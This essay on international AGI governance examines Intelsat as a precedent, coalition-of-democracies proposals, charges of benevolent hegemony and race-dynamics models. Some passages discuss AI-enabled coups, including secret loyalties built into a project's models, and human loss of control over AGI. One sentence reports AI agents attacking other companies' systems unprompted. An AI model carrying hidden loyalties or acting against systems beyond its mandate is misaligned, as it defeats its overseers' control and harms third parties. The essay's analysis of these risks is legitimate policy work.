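The original Intelsat is the best evidence that a powerful country will keep a promise to give up control. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. It wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed foreign countries' permission for ground stations on their territory.

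The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points beyond the American share, so the United States had to win some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 points, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, members decided most questions unanimously.

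Washington got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. As Washington had expected, they ended its dominant position. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management of the network away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

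The 1964 agreements had prepared for this by requiring the American government to call the talks and requiring the final agreements to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and to give all parties a part in making policy. Forethought's draft for AGI sets a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but few other rules for what follows. It doesn't specify who would call the talks, how countries would vote in them or what would happen if they failed. The United States would keep its majority if the interim terms simply continued.

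The comparison has a deeper problem, which is that no satellite could have let the United States disarm the Soviet Union. MacAskill and Hadshar worry about AGI because it might give its owners that kind of power, and a government that had it would have much less reason to compromise in 2045 than Washington had in 1969. The precedent is therefore most reassuring if AGI turns out to be less powerful than they fear. Forethought notes in reply that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. That gives the allies leverage during the treaty negotiations, but they could lose it later if AGI enables the United States to make the chipmaking machines it now buys from the Netherlands.

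The first Intelsat did help outsiders who joined. Its rules forbade it to charge some countries more than others, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor ones paid less too. But this depended on rich members wanting to support Intelsat. After the Cold War, the United States cared less about winning over the developing world, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The Soviet Union had started its own network, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

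### Are autocracies too dangerous to include?

One reason MacAskill and Hadshar give for preferring a coalition of democracies to a project that all countries govern concerns *moral diversity*, the range of moral views among those in charge. They think a good future needs compromise between people with different values, and that a diverse group will include at least some thoughtful people. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people increases the number represented by eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more power of ten.

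On this scale, though, most of the gain comes from the first democracy. The United States has about 343 million people. Adding the other eight founders brings the total to roughly 760 million, a gain of about a third of a power of ten. Adding the rest of the world would gain three times as much. If the step from the founders to the whole world is too small to matter, so is the step from an American project to an allied one, which MacAskill and Hadshar consider very important for other reasons.

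Population is also a poor measure of the variety of moral views. None of the nine founding countries is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and none has a Muslim majority. Many of the missing countries are democracies, such as Brazil, France and Botswana, so a wish to exclude autocrats cannot explain their absence. That wish is a stronger reason to deny the Chinese government a vote, because a Communist Party official on the board would not necessarily speak for the woman in Chengdu.

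MacAskill and Hadshar add that neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent most of the beings who matter morally, since most are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. That may be true, but it is no reason to care less about the billions of living people who would have no vote in the coalition.

They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the eight surveyed countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent. Giving everyone a say might therefore increase the risk of authoritarian rule.

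The survey is weak evidence about China, because it did not include China or Russia. The authoritarian answers came from places such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico. MacAskill and Hadshar do not explain how they combined the countries' results. If they weighted them by population, India alone would account for about two-fifths of the combined result. Respondents were also judging how to run their own country. A Kenyan who wants a stronger president might strongly oppose a foreign strongman who controls the world's most powerful AI. In the countries that would be in charge, the figure was still 31 per cent, nearly a third of the public.

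MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the project is less likely to become an autocracy if several leaders would have to act together to make it one. They illustrate this with what they call a very simplified model, in which the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian aims. The risk is then 20 per cent if one leader controls the project, but 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent, if four leaders would have to act together. The calculation assumes that the leaders' aims are independent.

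Recent evidence suggests that democracies tend to weaken at the same time. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) compare political systems using ratings from thousands of experts. They find that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The United States fell from 20th to 51st place in a single year, and its score for liberal democracy dropped by 24 per cent. That score covers courts, civil rights and checks on the president as well as elections. The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the first time in more than 50 years, the United States no longer counts as a liberal democracy. Its score for elections held steady, but that score is still based on the 2024 vote.

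Two other founders have had trouble. Nord and colleagues list Britain among the countries becoming more autocratic, mostly because freedom of expression and the media has declined. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law in 2024 but failed, and the country's recovery shows that democratic institutions can hold. Six of the nine founders, including South Korea, still count as liberal democracies. The United States, Britain and Canada are in the category below, near the cutoff.

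These ratings measure institutions, not leaders' private aims, so they cannot confirm or refute the 20 per cent figure. But they make it hard to believe that the leaders' aims are independent of one another. Suppose each leader has a 10 per cent chance of authoritarian aims in ordinary times, which make up 80 per cent of history, and a 60 per cent chance during a wave like the present one. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four leaders have such aims at once rises to 2.6 per cent, about 16 times the original estimate. If the four countries change leaders every four years until 2045, or about five times, the chance that this happens at least once is about 12 per cent.

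One reader of the essay, who writes as Ebenezer Dukakis, objected on related grounds that people often agree more with some foreigners than with their compatriots, so the politics of the member states could merge and fail together. He would design the system to survive several failures at once.

Fewer than four leaders may also be enough. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, and under the draft treaty it might be able to make major ones alone too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar co-wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, or the head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its models. If the company that trained the coalition's AI built in such loyalties,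 the board might never notice, even with eight honest prime ministers on it.

A 12 per cent risk is better than 20 per cent, so there is still a case for sharing control among several governments. But the model gives no reason to exclude autocracies. Requiring China's approval in addition to that of four democracies could not raise the risk, even if the Chinese leader was certain to have authoritarian aims. The risk would rise only if autocracies' votes could replace those of democracies, which matters for proposals that would include China as an equal member.

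### An unjust list that Washington might accept

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its central idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the Americans run the project from day to day. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says it is unhappy about this, but argues that the United States would not approve a fairer plan. If people demand a global democracy, the United States may refuse and build AGI alone, and outsiders would then have no promises and no allied governments to restrain the US government.

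MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance in AI through a monopoly that it largely controls, while its allies shared the cost and secured its supply of chips. If these gains did not persuade the United States, its allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China or start a rival project. He admits that such threats are far from likely today, but he thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that whoever lacked it might lose all power.

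This is a serious defence of the American majority, but a weaker one of the tiny share for outsiders. The project could also reserve the 23 per cent that is for sale, and the United States would still own 52 per cent. China's free share would rise to about 2.9 per cent, enough for a seat on the board if free shares counted towards one, and every other outsider's share would more than triple. The project would have to replace the lost investment, but it could do so without asking Washington to give up any votes.

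Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a different compromise, a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading AI companies. He expects Washington to consult its allies but make the decisions itself. The allies' main protection would be the threat to leave, but if the data centres were all in the United States, as he suggests, allies that left could not take the hardware with them. Forethought's voting rules and kill switches seem to offer the allies more protection.

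Belfield would keep China out because he fears espionage, but he would let it verify what the project was doing, much as the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear weapons. Verification could reassure a rival government that no surprise attack was coming, but the plan offers less to that government's citizens. Belfield discusses benefits for poorer countries in a footnote. He gives moral reasons for sharing, but observes that many international agreements are exchanges and that someone still needs to work out what bargaining power those countries have.

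In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and others, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies pool their computers, researchers and data to build their own frontier models, without the United States or China. Otherwise, they argue, these countries must either depend on foreign AI that its owners can withdraw or do without it and fall behind. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

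Computing power would be much harder to find. In the data Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, about as much as one Huawei site at Horinger. The European Union plans five centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but most of those chips would have to come from American companies, and the US government could restrict the sales.

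The memo describes what members would gain and contains no definite guarantees for anyone else. Even without guarantees, a third source of frontier AI could help outsiders. If Washington cut off the hospital in Nairobi, the hospital could turn to a supplier in Europe or Asia, so no single board would decide its access. Forethought's plan would rule this out because it depends on there being only one project. The hospital in Chengdu might also benefit, but only if the new coalition was willing to sell to China and the United States did not require it to refuse as a condition of supplying it with chips.

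## The charge of benevolent hegemony

Amodei and MacAskill promise outsiders different things, but under both plans a few powerful countries would hold the most advanced AI and decide for themselves whether they had kept their promises. Critics call this *benevolent hegemony*, a phrase that two supporters of American power popularized as praise in the 1990s.

### Better than any realistic alternative

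In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (1996), the conservative writers William Kristol and Robert Kagan proposed "benevolent global hegemony" as America's role after the Cold War. They worried that Americans were losing interest in the rest of the world. The United States spent about $260 billion a year on defence, more than the next six powers combined, and they wanted to add $60 billion to $80 billion. They argued that countries such as China and Iran would be less likely to compete with America if it was plainly "futile" to try. They also wanted a strategy for containing China and eventually changing its regime.

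Kristol and Kagan defined a hegemon as simply a leader with far more influence and authority than anyone else. The presidents of Russia and China had denounced "hegemonism" in April 1996, and Kristol and Kagan advised Americans to take the charge as a compliment.

In *The Benevolent Empire*, Kagan (1998) argued that other countries should welcome American dominance. He wrote that it was good for "a vast portion of the world's population" and better than "all realistic alternatives". The United States had rebuilt economies in Europe and Asia that then competed with its own, and had risked nuclear attack to protect its allies. Kagan called this enlightened self-interest that came close to generosity. He doubted that France, China, Germany, Japan or Russia would use such power better. He also rejected a balance of power among equals, because the great powers of the eighteenth century had fought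 in almost every decade.

The case for an AI coalition has much the same structure.

| Part of the argument | American dominance, 1996–98 | AI coalition, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | So large that competing is futile | 12 to 24 months and growing, until adversaries do better to stop competing |
| Rival governments | Contain them and, in China's case, eventually change the regime | "Contain and outcompete" those that stay committed to repression |
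| Other countries | Allies are better off than non-allies | Staying outside becomes "less and less attractive" |
| Comparison | Another dominant power, or several equal ones | A Chinese lead, or a close race |

This resemblance doesn't refute the AI case. A West German in 1960 had excellent reasons to prefer American power to Soviet power. But nearly all of Kagan's evidence concerns allies, and dominance could be good for a vast portion of humanity and still be bad for people outside the alliance. In the 1990s, the people most like the woman in Chengdu lived in Iraq, Iran and Libya. Kristol and Kagan cite the sanctions on those countries as an example of American influence, without considering how the sanctions affected the people there.

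Kagan's history is selective too. He places the first "Concert of Europe" in the violent eighteenth century, but historians usually give that name to the system of regular consultation that began in 1815. Under it, the great powers avoided war with one another for almost 40 years.

Kristol and Kagan also quote a Serbian politician who said that America's satellites were in a better position than countries that were not satellites. Amodei's hope that staying outside will become less attractive depends on a similar gap between members and outsiders. Suppose a country's prospects score 100 outside the bloc and 110 inside. The bloc could double the gap by raising members to 120, which need not hurt anyone else, or by lowering outsiders to 90. Sharing new medicines among members raises their score, while denying chips to China lowers an outsider's. Many applicants would therefore be poor evidence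 that the coalition was good for those outside it.

The AI case has one argument that the older case lacked, which is that time for safety work would benefit outsiders even if the bloc cared nothing for them. But Kristol and Kagan were defending dominance that the United States already had. An outsider could accept a hegemon that had behaved tolerably for decades and still object to the creation of a much stronger one.

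### Power held in trust

The idea that the powerful hold their power for others is much older. In 1783 the East India Company, a British trading company, ruled about 30 million people in India, and Parliament was debating a bill to take away its power to govern them. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke accepted that the Company had a legal charter. But he argued that all political power over people departs from their natural equality, so its holders must use it for the benefit of those they rule. He called such power a trust, whose holders must answer for how they use it and lose it if they seriously abuse it.

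Burke wanted the Company to answer to Parliament, which had granted its powers and, he thought, was the only body able to correct it. He didn't propose that it answer to Indians, though he did care how it treated them. In the same speech, in a passage reprinted as *Speech in Commons on India*, he complained that young Englishmen governed the country "without sympathy with the natives".

Burke used the idea of a trust to accuse people who already held power, but the victors of the First World War used it to justify taking more. They divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire under *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*. The article described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and their well-being as "a sacred trust of civilization", so "advanced nations" would act as their tutors. Each governing power had to report annually to the League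 on the territory it governed, and a permanent commission examined the reports. The article required the inhabitants' wishes to be a principal consideration in choosing the governing power only for some former Ottoman lands, and it gave the inhabitants no right to complain or to dismiss the power governing them.

The phrase "sacred trust" returned in 1945. In the *Declaration Regarding Non-Self-Governing Territories*, part of the United Nations Charter, colonial powers accepted as a "sacred trust" the duty to promote the well-being of the people they governed. Article 73 made those people's interests "paramount" and required the governing powers to develop self-government. The powers also had to send the Secretary-General statistics about living conditions, but could withhold some for security or constitutional reasons. President Truman applied the same phrase that year to America's monopoly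 of the atomic bomb.

By 1960 most governments had lost patience with this arrangement. That year the General Assembly adopted resolution 1514, the *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, by 89 votes to none. The resolution stated that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The United States, Britain and France were among the nine countries that abstained. Britain had told the Assembly that some 500 million people had gained their freedom from British rule since 1939. Australia and New Zealand agreed with Britain that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase, and Australia added that without its efforts the people of New Guinea would have no immediate hope of self-government.

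William Bain's 2003 book *Between Anarchy and Society* traces this history. Lang (2004), in a review with the same title, found Bain's account so sympathetic that its ending surprised him. Bain describes some trustees who acted from good motives, such as a wish to atone for the slave trade, but concludes that trusteeship is "imperial by nature". In his view, people deserve respect because they are human, whether or not respecting them produces peace, wealth or good order. A coalition that ruled people as a trustee could therefore wrong them even if it delivered every medicine it had promised. Bain's objection is weaker against a bloc that merely sells medicines to China, because selling to people is not governing them.

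### Who makes the charge about AI

Li Qiang, China's premier, warned an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He did not name the United States. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had asked at the Paris AI summit that February for access for everyone, especially in the global South, where computing power and money are scarcest. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". (Hyperscalers are the companies that own the largest data centres.)

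Modi and Carney were not replying to Amodei, and Carney supports cooperation among democracies. But Carney's worry would apply to any coalition in which one member outweighs all the others. Tegmark also reports private remarks making the same charge against Amodei's own plan.

The charge is convenient for Beijing, which wants the chips and doesn't let its own citizens make such complaints about the Party. The United Nations faced a similar problem in 1960, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had put colonialism on the agenda. The British delegate replied that since 1939 the Soviet Union had forcibly absorbed all or part of six countries, with 22 million people.

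That was a good answer to Khrushchev, but it did nothing for people in Britain's colonies. Forty-three Asian and African states wrote their own declaration, and Tunisia's delegate asked the Assembly not to let the issue become a struggle between East and West. The Assembly rejected the Soviet draft and adopted the Asian and African one. Similarly, a democracy can answer Li Qiang by pointing to Xinjiang, but it would need a different answer for a hospital in Nairobi.

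### Judging its own case

Someone has to decide which governments count as adversaries, whether they have broken the rules and when the restrictions on them end. The members would decide in Amodei's plan, and the founders could in Forethought's. Either group would have a large stake in these decisions, since a country it ruled against would be a weaker competitor.

Kagan thought that the strongest power should sometimes act first and then ask its partners to join. He argued that giving an equal say to countries with unequal power often leaves a problem unsolved. His example in 1998 was Iraq, where France and Russia could stop the United States from acting but could not deal with Saddam Hussein themselves. Five years later the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval, to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. The countries that objected had been right to doubt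 the evidence, but they could not make Washington wait.

It is also hard to prove a self-appointed judge wrong afterwards. The Quincy Institute's *Robert Kagan's Selective Memory* (2022) complains that Kagan can interpret any world event as evidence that American leadership is indispensable. Supporters of an AI coalition could easily do the same. If Beijing relaxed its censorship after five years of chip controls, they could credit the controls, and if it tightened it, they could say the controls were more necessary than ever. They could guard against this by announcing in advance what result would lead them to ease the controls.

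The political scientist G. John Ikenberry is more hopeful. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a state that comes out of a major war far stronger than the others can gain by limiting its own power. When it accepts rules and joins institutions that give weaker states a voice, they stop fearing that it will dominate or abandon them. It gives up some freedom now but keeps their cooperation for longer. His main example is the order that the United States built with its allies after 1945. America's open political system also helps, because foreign governments can see decisions coming and lobby against them. The first Intelsat fits this pattern well.

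Ikenberry's reply is persuasive for Canada or the Netherlands, which would sit on the coalition's committees. Kagan himself cites historians who thought the Europeans had "managed" the Americans during the early Cold War. The reply is much less persuasive for China, because rules that members make for one another protect an outsider only if the outsider can invoke them, and neither AI plan provides a court or panel where it could do so. Even allies have doubts, and Carney said in the same 2026 speech that countries had long known the strongest would exempt themselves from the rules when it suited them.

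### Interest and service

Kristol and Kagan wrote that America's moral goals and its fundamental interests are "almost always in harmony". If so, it is hard to tell which of the two drives its policy. Europe's colonial powers similarly combined moral goals with their own interests in Africa. At conferences in Berlin in 1884 and Brussels in 1890, they agreed to suppress slavery and develop the continent through trade, largely for the benefit of European business. Lang, drawing on Bain's book, recounts that King Leopold of Belgium then used the agreements to extract the Congo's resources without concern for the people who lived there. But Britain later cited the same agreements against Leopold, so the promises had some value even though he had not meant them.

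Anthropic has an obvious interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. But it also loses customers by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, so greed alone doesn't explain its position. Forethought partly avoids this objection by admitting that the founding group it proposes is unjust and that it chose the terms to win over the US government.

A self-interested motive doesn't make a policy harmful. A patient in Chengdu would recover just as well on a drug sold for profit. Motives matter because they help predict what the bloc would do once serving outsiders became expensive. Kagan has real evidence here, since the United States created strong competitors for its own industry by helping Europe and Asia recover. But it was helping friends, whom it also needed against the Soviet Union.

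The most revealing cases would be those where an AI coalition helps a rival country's people to its own members' disadvantage. Selling a cancer drug to China at cost would be a good example, because the Communist Party might take the credit and grow more popular. Publishing safety research is a weaker example, because safer Chinese AI also protects Americans.

### Are outsiders treated as wards?

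Under the definition in Bain's *The idea of trusteeship in international society*, trusteeship presupposes people whom others consider unable to run their own affairs without harming themselves. The League applied this description to entire peoples, but Amodei does not. He condemns governments, promises each member full authority over its own affairs, and in 2024 hoped that uncensored information would help Chinese citizens win reforms for themselves. On the whole, the objection that outsiders are treated as wards is unfair to him.

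The charge applies better to MacAskill and Hadshar's suggestion, drawn from the 24-country survey, that giving everyone a say might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. This resembles the argument that colonies were politically unprepared for independence, which the UN General Assembly rejected in 1960. The cases differ in that the colonies wanted to govern themselves, whereas a Kenyan vote on the AI project's board would help govern everyone. But if the project became powerful enough to govern Kenya, Kenya would also lose part of its self-government if it had no vote on the board.

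One can want to protect people without looking down on them, but Burke's example shows how easily the two mix. Dartmouth's *In Praise of Edmund Burke's Speech on Fox's East India Bill* (2020), by a writer who grew up partly in India, admires him for not pitying Indians as people who needed English interference. Burke described them as a civilised people with ancient cities, laws and banks, but in the same passage he contrasted them with "gangs of savages" in South America. He seems to have thought that Indians deserved good government partly because they ranked high enough on a European scale of civilisation.

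An AI coalition with entry standards would also rank countries. It could make the ranking less insulting by setting standards for what governments do, such as whether they use AI to repress people, and holding its own members to the same standards. The duty Amodei proposes, to reject AI-powered repression, roughly fits this approach, though it would only become clear whether the coalition applied its standards equally when a founding member broke them.

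### A kind master is still a master

A person can dominate others without wishing them harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a well-meaning master who has the legal right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, the slaves have a good deal of it, a conclusion some people find deeply counterintuitive. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done much to revive the opposing view, told Persuasion that for the ancient Romans, having a master made a person unfree, even if the master was kind and gentle.

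On this view, making the bloc more generous would not answer the objection. Supporters of American power have conceded something similar. Kagan and Kristol write in *The Present Danger* that the norms Americans call international really reflect American and West European principles. They think most foreign opponents of American hegemony object to the "inescapable reality of American power" and would still resent a more restrained United States. Kagan and Kristol offer this as a reason to ignore the complaint, but Pettit would probably say the opponents had identified the right problem.

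The usual reply is that a country can lead others without ruling them. The National Interest's *American As Global Hegemon* argues that other countries accepted America's rise because they knew it did not intend to exercise imperial control. There is a lot of truth in this. Kenya, for example, has no American governor, and its voters choose their own president. Refusing to sell someone a chip is also very different from using physical force against them. A shop does not dominate the customers it turns away, because they can go to another shop.

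This reply weakens as the number of suppliers falls. Burke said that nobody in the East India Company's territories ate "a mouthful of rice" without its permission. If Kenya's hospitals, banks and power stations all ran on AI from a single bloc, the bloc could threaten to switch it off during a trade dispute. Even without a threat, a prudent Kenyan government would avoid annoying the bloc. Amodei's plan would increase this dependence if it kept rival suppliers far behind, and Forethought's plan requires a single project. Open-weight models reduce it, because a hospital can keep them.

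Kagan's question, "compared with whom?", is harder to dismiss. If democracies gave up a lead in AI and the Chinese Communist Party took it, outsiders might exchange a fairly kind master for a cruel one, and people in Taiwan would have particular reason to regret it. This is a good reason for democracies not to give up their lead unilaterally, but a much weaker reason to hold it without restrictions. They could accept outside inspectors, a fixed date for renegotiation or an independent complaints panel without handing anything to Beijing. Some restrictions might slow the coalition enough to lose its lead, and supporters could reasonably reject those, but they would have to show this for each restriction.

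### Acting for another government's people

People in China already live under a power that they did not elect and cannot vote out. Supporters of a coalition can therefore argue that a weaker Chinese state would leave its people less dominated overall, and Pettit's theory gives this argument some support. Gädeke (2016) explains in *The Domination of States* that Pettit thinks every people should be free from outside domination, but that only a *representative* state can claim this protection for itself. A fully representative state is one that its citizens control through elections and other means, though Pettit would also accept some undemocratic governments that don't oppress anyone. He thinks it would be "madness" to protect an oppressive state in this way, because it might then be free to murder its own citizens, and he can even applaud outside control over such a state.

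By this standard, the government in Beijing would probably lose its claim, mainly because of how it treats Uyghurs and other dissenters. Gädeke replies that China's people would still have theirs. Even people who cannot vote keep the power to take over their state and rebuild it, and an outside master can take that power away. She imagines a small country, A, ruled by a dictator and dominated by a stronger neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set up a free government. That government can carry out its plans only while B is pleased or indifferent, so the people of A are still not free.

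Gädeke also objects to weighing outsiders' domination of a state against the relief it might bring to the people who live there. A repressive state may still keep the currency stable and enforce contracts for its citizens, so outsiders who control the state also control things that ordinary people depend on. If the stronger state does the weighing alone, she argues, that is already an act of domination, even if the state has a good moral reason. She thinks outsiders may sometimes interfere, but only under shared institutions with the authority to permit it.

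This is a convincing argument against the idea that Beijing's authority passes to someone else because it rules without consent. A government that doesn't represent the woman in Chengdu leaves her without a representative, but that doesn't make Washington her representative. Gädeke's position is weaker in practice, because the most obvious shared institution is the United Nations Security Council, where China has a veto. If outsiders had to wait for the Council's permission, they could do almost nothing to stop repression in China.

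But democracies don't need to represent the Chinese people to refuse to help China's police. Burke thought that Parliament had to act against the East India Company because Parliament had granted the Company its powers and would be an accomplice if it stood by. Washington did not give the Chinese Communist Party its power, so this argument would not entitle Washington to choose China's rulers. It does apply to the chips and software that American companies sell. If a Chinese police force uses them to track Uyghurs, the United States has its own responsibility to stop the sales.

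Burke also set four conditions for taking power from the East India Company. The matter had to be important, the abuse had to be great, habitual and incurable under the existing system, and all of this had to be obvious to him. The first three conditions clearly hold for the repression in Xinjiang. The fourth is uncertain. Protest and economic strain helped end China's covid restrictions in 2022, but nothing comparable has happened for the Uyghurs. Even if all four held, they would more clearly support ending particular kinds of help to the Chinese state than keeping the whole country behind.

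If Chinese citizens replaced their government in 2035 and held free elections, the new government could apply to join the coalition under Amodei's plan. The existing members would decide whether it met their standards. Until they admitted it, Chinese hospitals might still be unable to buy the best chips, even if Chinese voters wanted them.

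## The case for including rival states from the start

Amodei and Forethought would let existing members decide whether China may join. Other writers want China to take part from the start, although few of them trust its government more than Amodei does. They argue that AI's worst dangers would cross the coalition's borders, and that no group of countries can control those dangers if one of the two leading developers stays outside.

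### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark argued in 2024 that the entente strategy would start a "suicide race", which neither side could win, unlike an arms race. It would be a disaster for both sides as soon as either one built AGI. He thinks people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it, so an American AGI would threaten Americans as much as a Chinese one would. He expects that if democracies race, China will too, and both will neglect safety to save time.

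Amodei accepts that people could lose control of AI, but he wrote in November that with the right choices the risks can be "very small". If he is right, someone can win the race, and who wins matters a great deal. A permanent dictatorship and a loss of control would both harm the woman in Chengdu. Noosphere89, a commenter on Tegmark's essay, suspected that the two sides mainly disagree about which is more likely.

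MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a bid for dominance might also provoke an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman examine this risk for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. If American officials expect it to give its owner a decisive military advantage, Chinese officials can expect the same and have a strong motive to stop the American project before it succeeds. This makes the race dangerous, and they recommend that states control superintelligence together. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world, so that both get the technology at the same time. That would preserve the balance of power between the two but would not address the imbalance between them and other countries, such as Brazil.

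An attack is far from certain, because bombing American data centres could start a nuclear war.

Jordan Ryan makes a more practical argument in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), an article for the Toda Peace Institute. Inspectors must be able to look "where the risks actually sit", and a coalition of democracies can inspect only its own laboratories. Ryan adds that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped write. Governments designed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as friends.

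Ryan also discusses the failure of a draft system for checking that countries obeyed the ban on biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001 after ten years of talks. He sensibly concludes that governments should start designing inspections for AI early, but this doesn't show that inspectors could find a secret training run. The nuclear treaty isn't an entirely encouraging precedent for outsiders either, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members.

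### How competition affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a mathematical version of Tegmark's claim that racing makes everyone careless. It models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its progress is *c* − *s*, and the team with the most progress wins.
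3. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Each team chooses the level of safety *s* that is best for it given what the others do, and this level depends on what the teams know. If none of the *n* teams knows any capability, even its own, they all choose *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would do better to cut its own and overtake.

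These formulas give the chances of disaster. When *μ* is 1, a team can make up for almost any lack of ability by taking risks, but ability matters much more when *μ* is 10.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
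| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 14% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. But knowing every team's strength can be safer than knowing only your own, as in the third row, because a leader that can see it is well ahead doesn't need to gamble.

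A third team usually adds danger by narrowing the gaps between teams. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so in that case it can take more precautions and still win.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites this exception against Anthropic's claim that a close race discourages responsible development. It isn't his best evidence, because AI companies can test their rivals' public models within days. The last column is therefore probably closer to the real race, and in that column a bigger lead makes the winner safer.

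The same formula gives Anthropic a reason for caution, because the leader's safety also depends on its rival's enmity, meaning how much the rival minds losing. Suppose a bloc cuts off a rival's chips, which doubles the bloc's lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raises the rival's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety stays at 0.5, so the chip controls have made nobody safer.

The model is also weaker evidence against inspections than it looks. Its teams learn about one another's capabilities but cannot check one another's precautions or make binding promises about them, and a treaty with inspectors is meant to make both possible.

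### Would a large lead bring China to the table?

Anthropic expects a commanding American lead to make cooperation with China on safety more likely, because Washington would negotiate from strength. Ding criticises the paper that makes this claim in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his ChinAI newsletter.

Ding first objects that the predicted date for transformative AI keeps moving back. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic's scenarios were set in 2028. Ding jokes that AGI is always "two years away from being two years away". This objection is now out of date. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about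 the summer. Ding wrote only a few sentences about the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

His second objection, that powerful technologies spread slowly, is stronger. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code spent their Fridays, for a time, cleaning up the AI's output. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so a Chinese company could match the best American model without China matching American power. But AI can be used for cyberattacks without an army or a hospital reorganising itself. Last summer, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems even though nobody had adopted them for that purpose.

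Ding also rejects the choice between democratic leadership and an authoritarian future. He thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to worldwide repression, and he compares that reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. American and Chinese AI are also hard to separate. For example, Perplexity, an American company, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model. However, Ding doesn't develop a third scenario, so he shows that Anthropic's comparison is incomplete but not which future is more likely.

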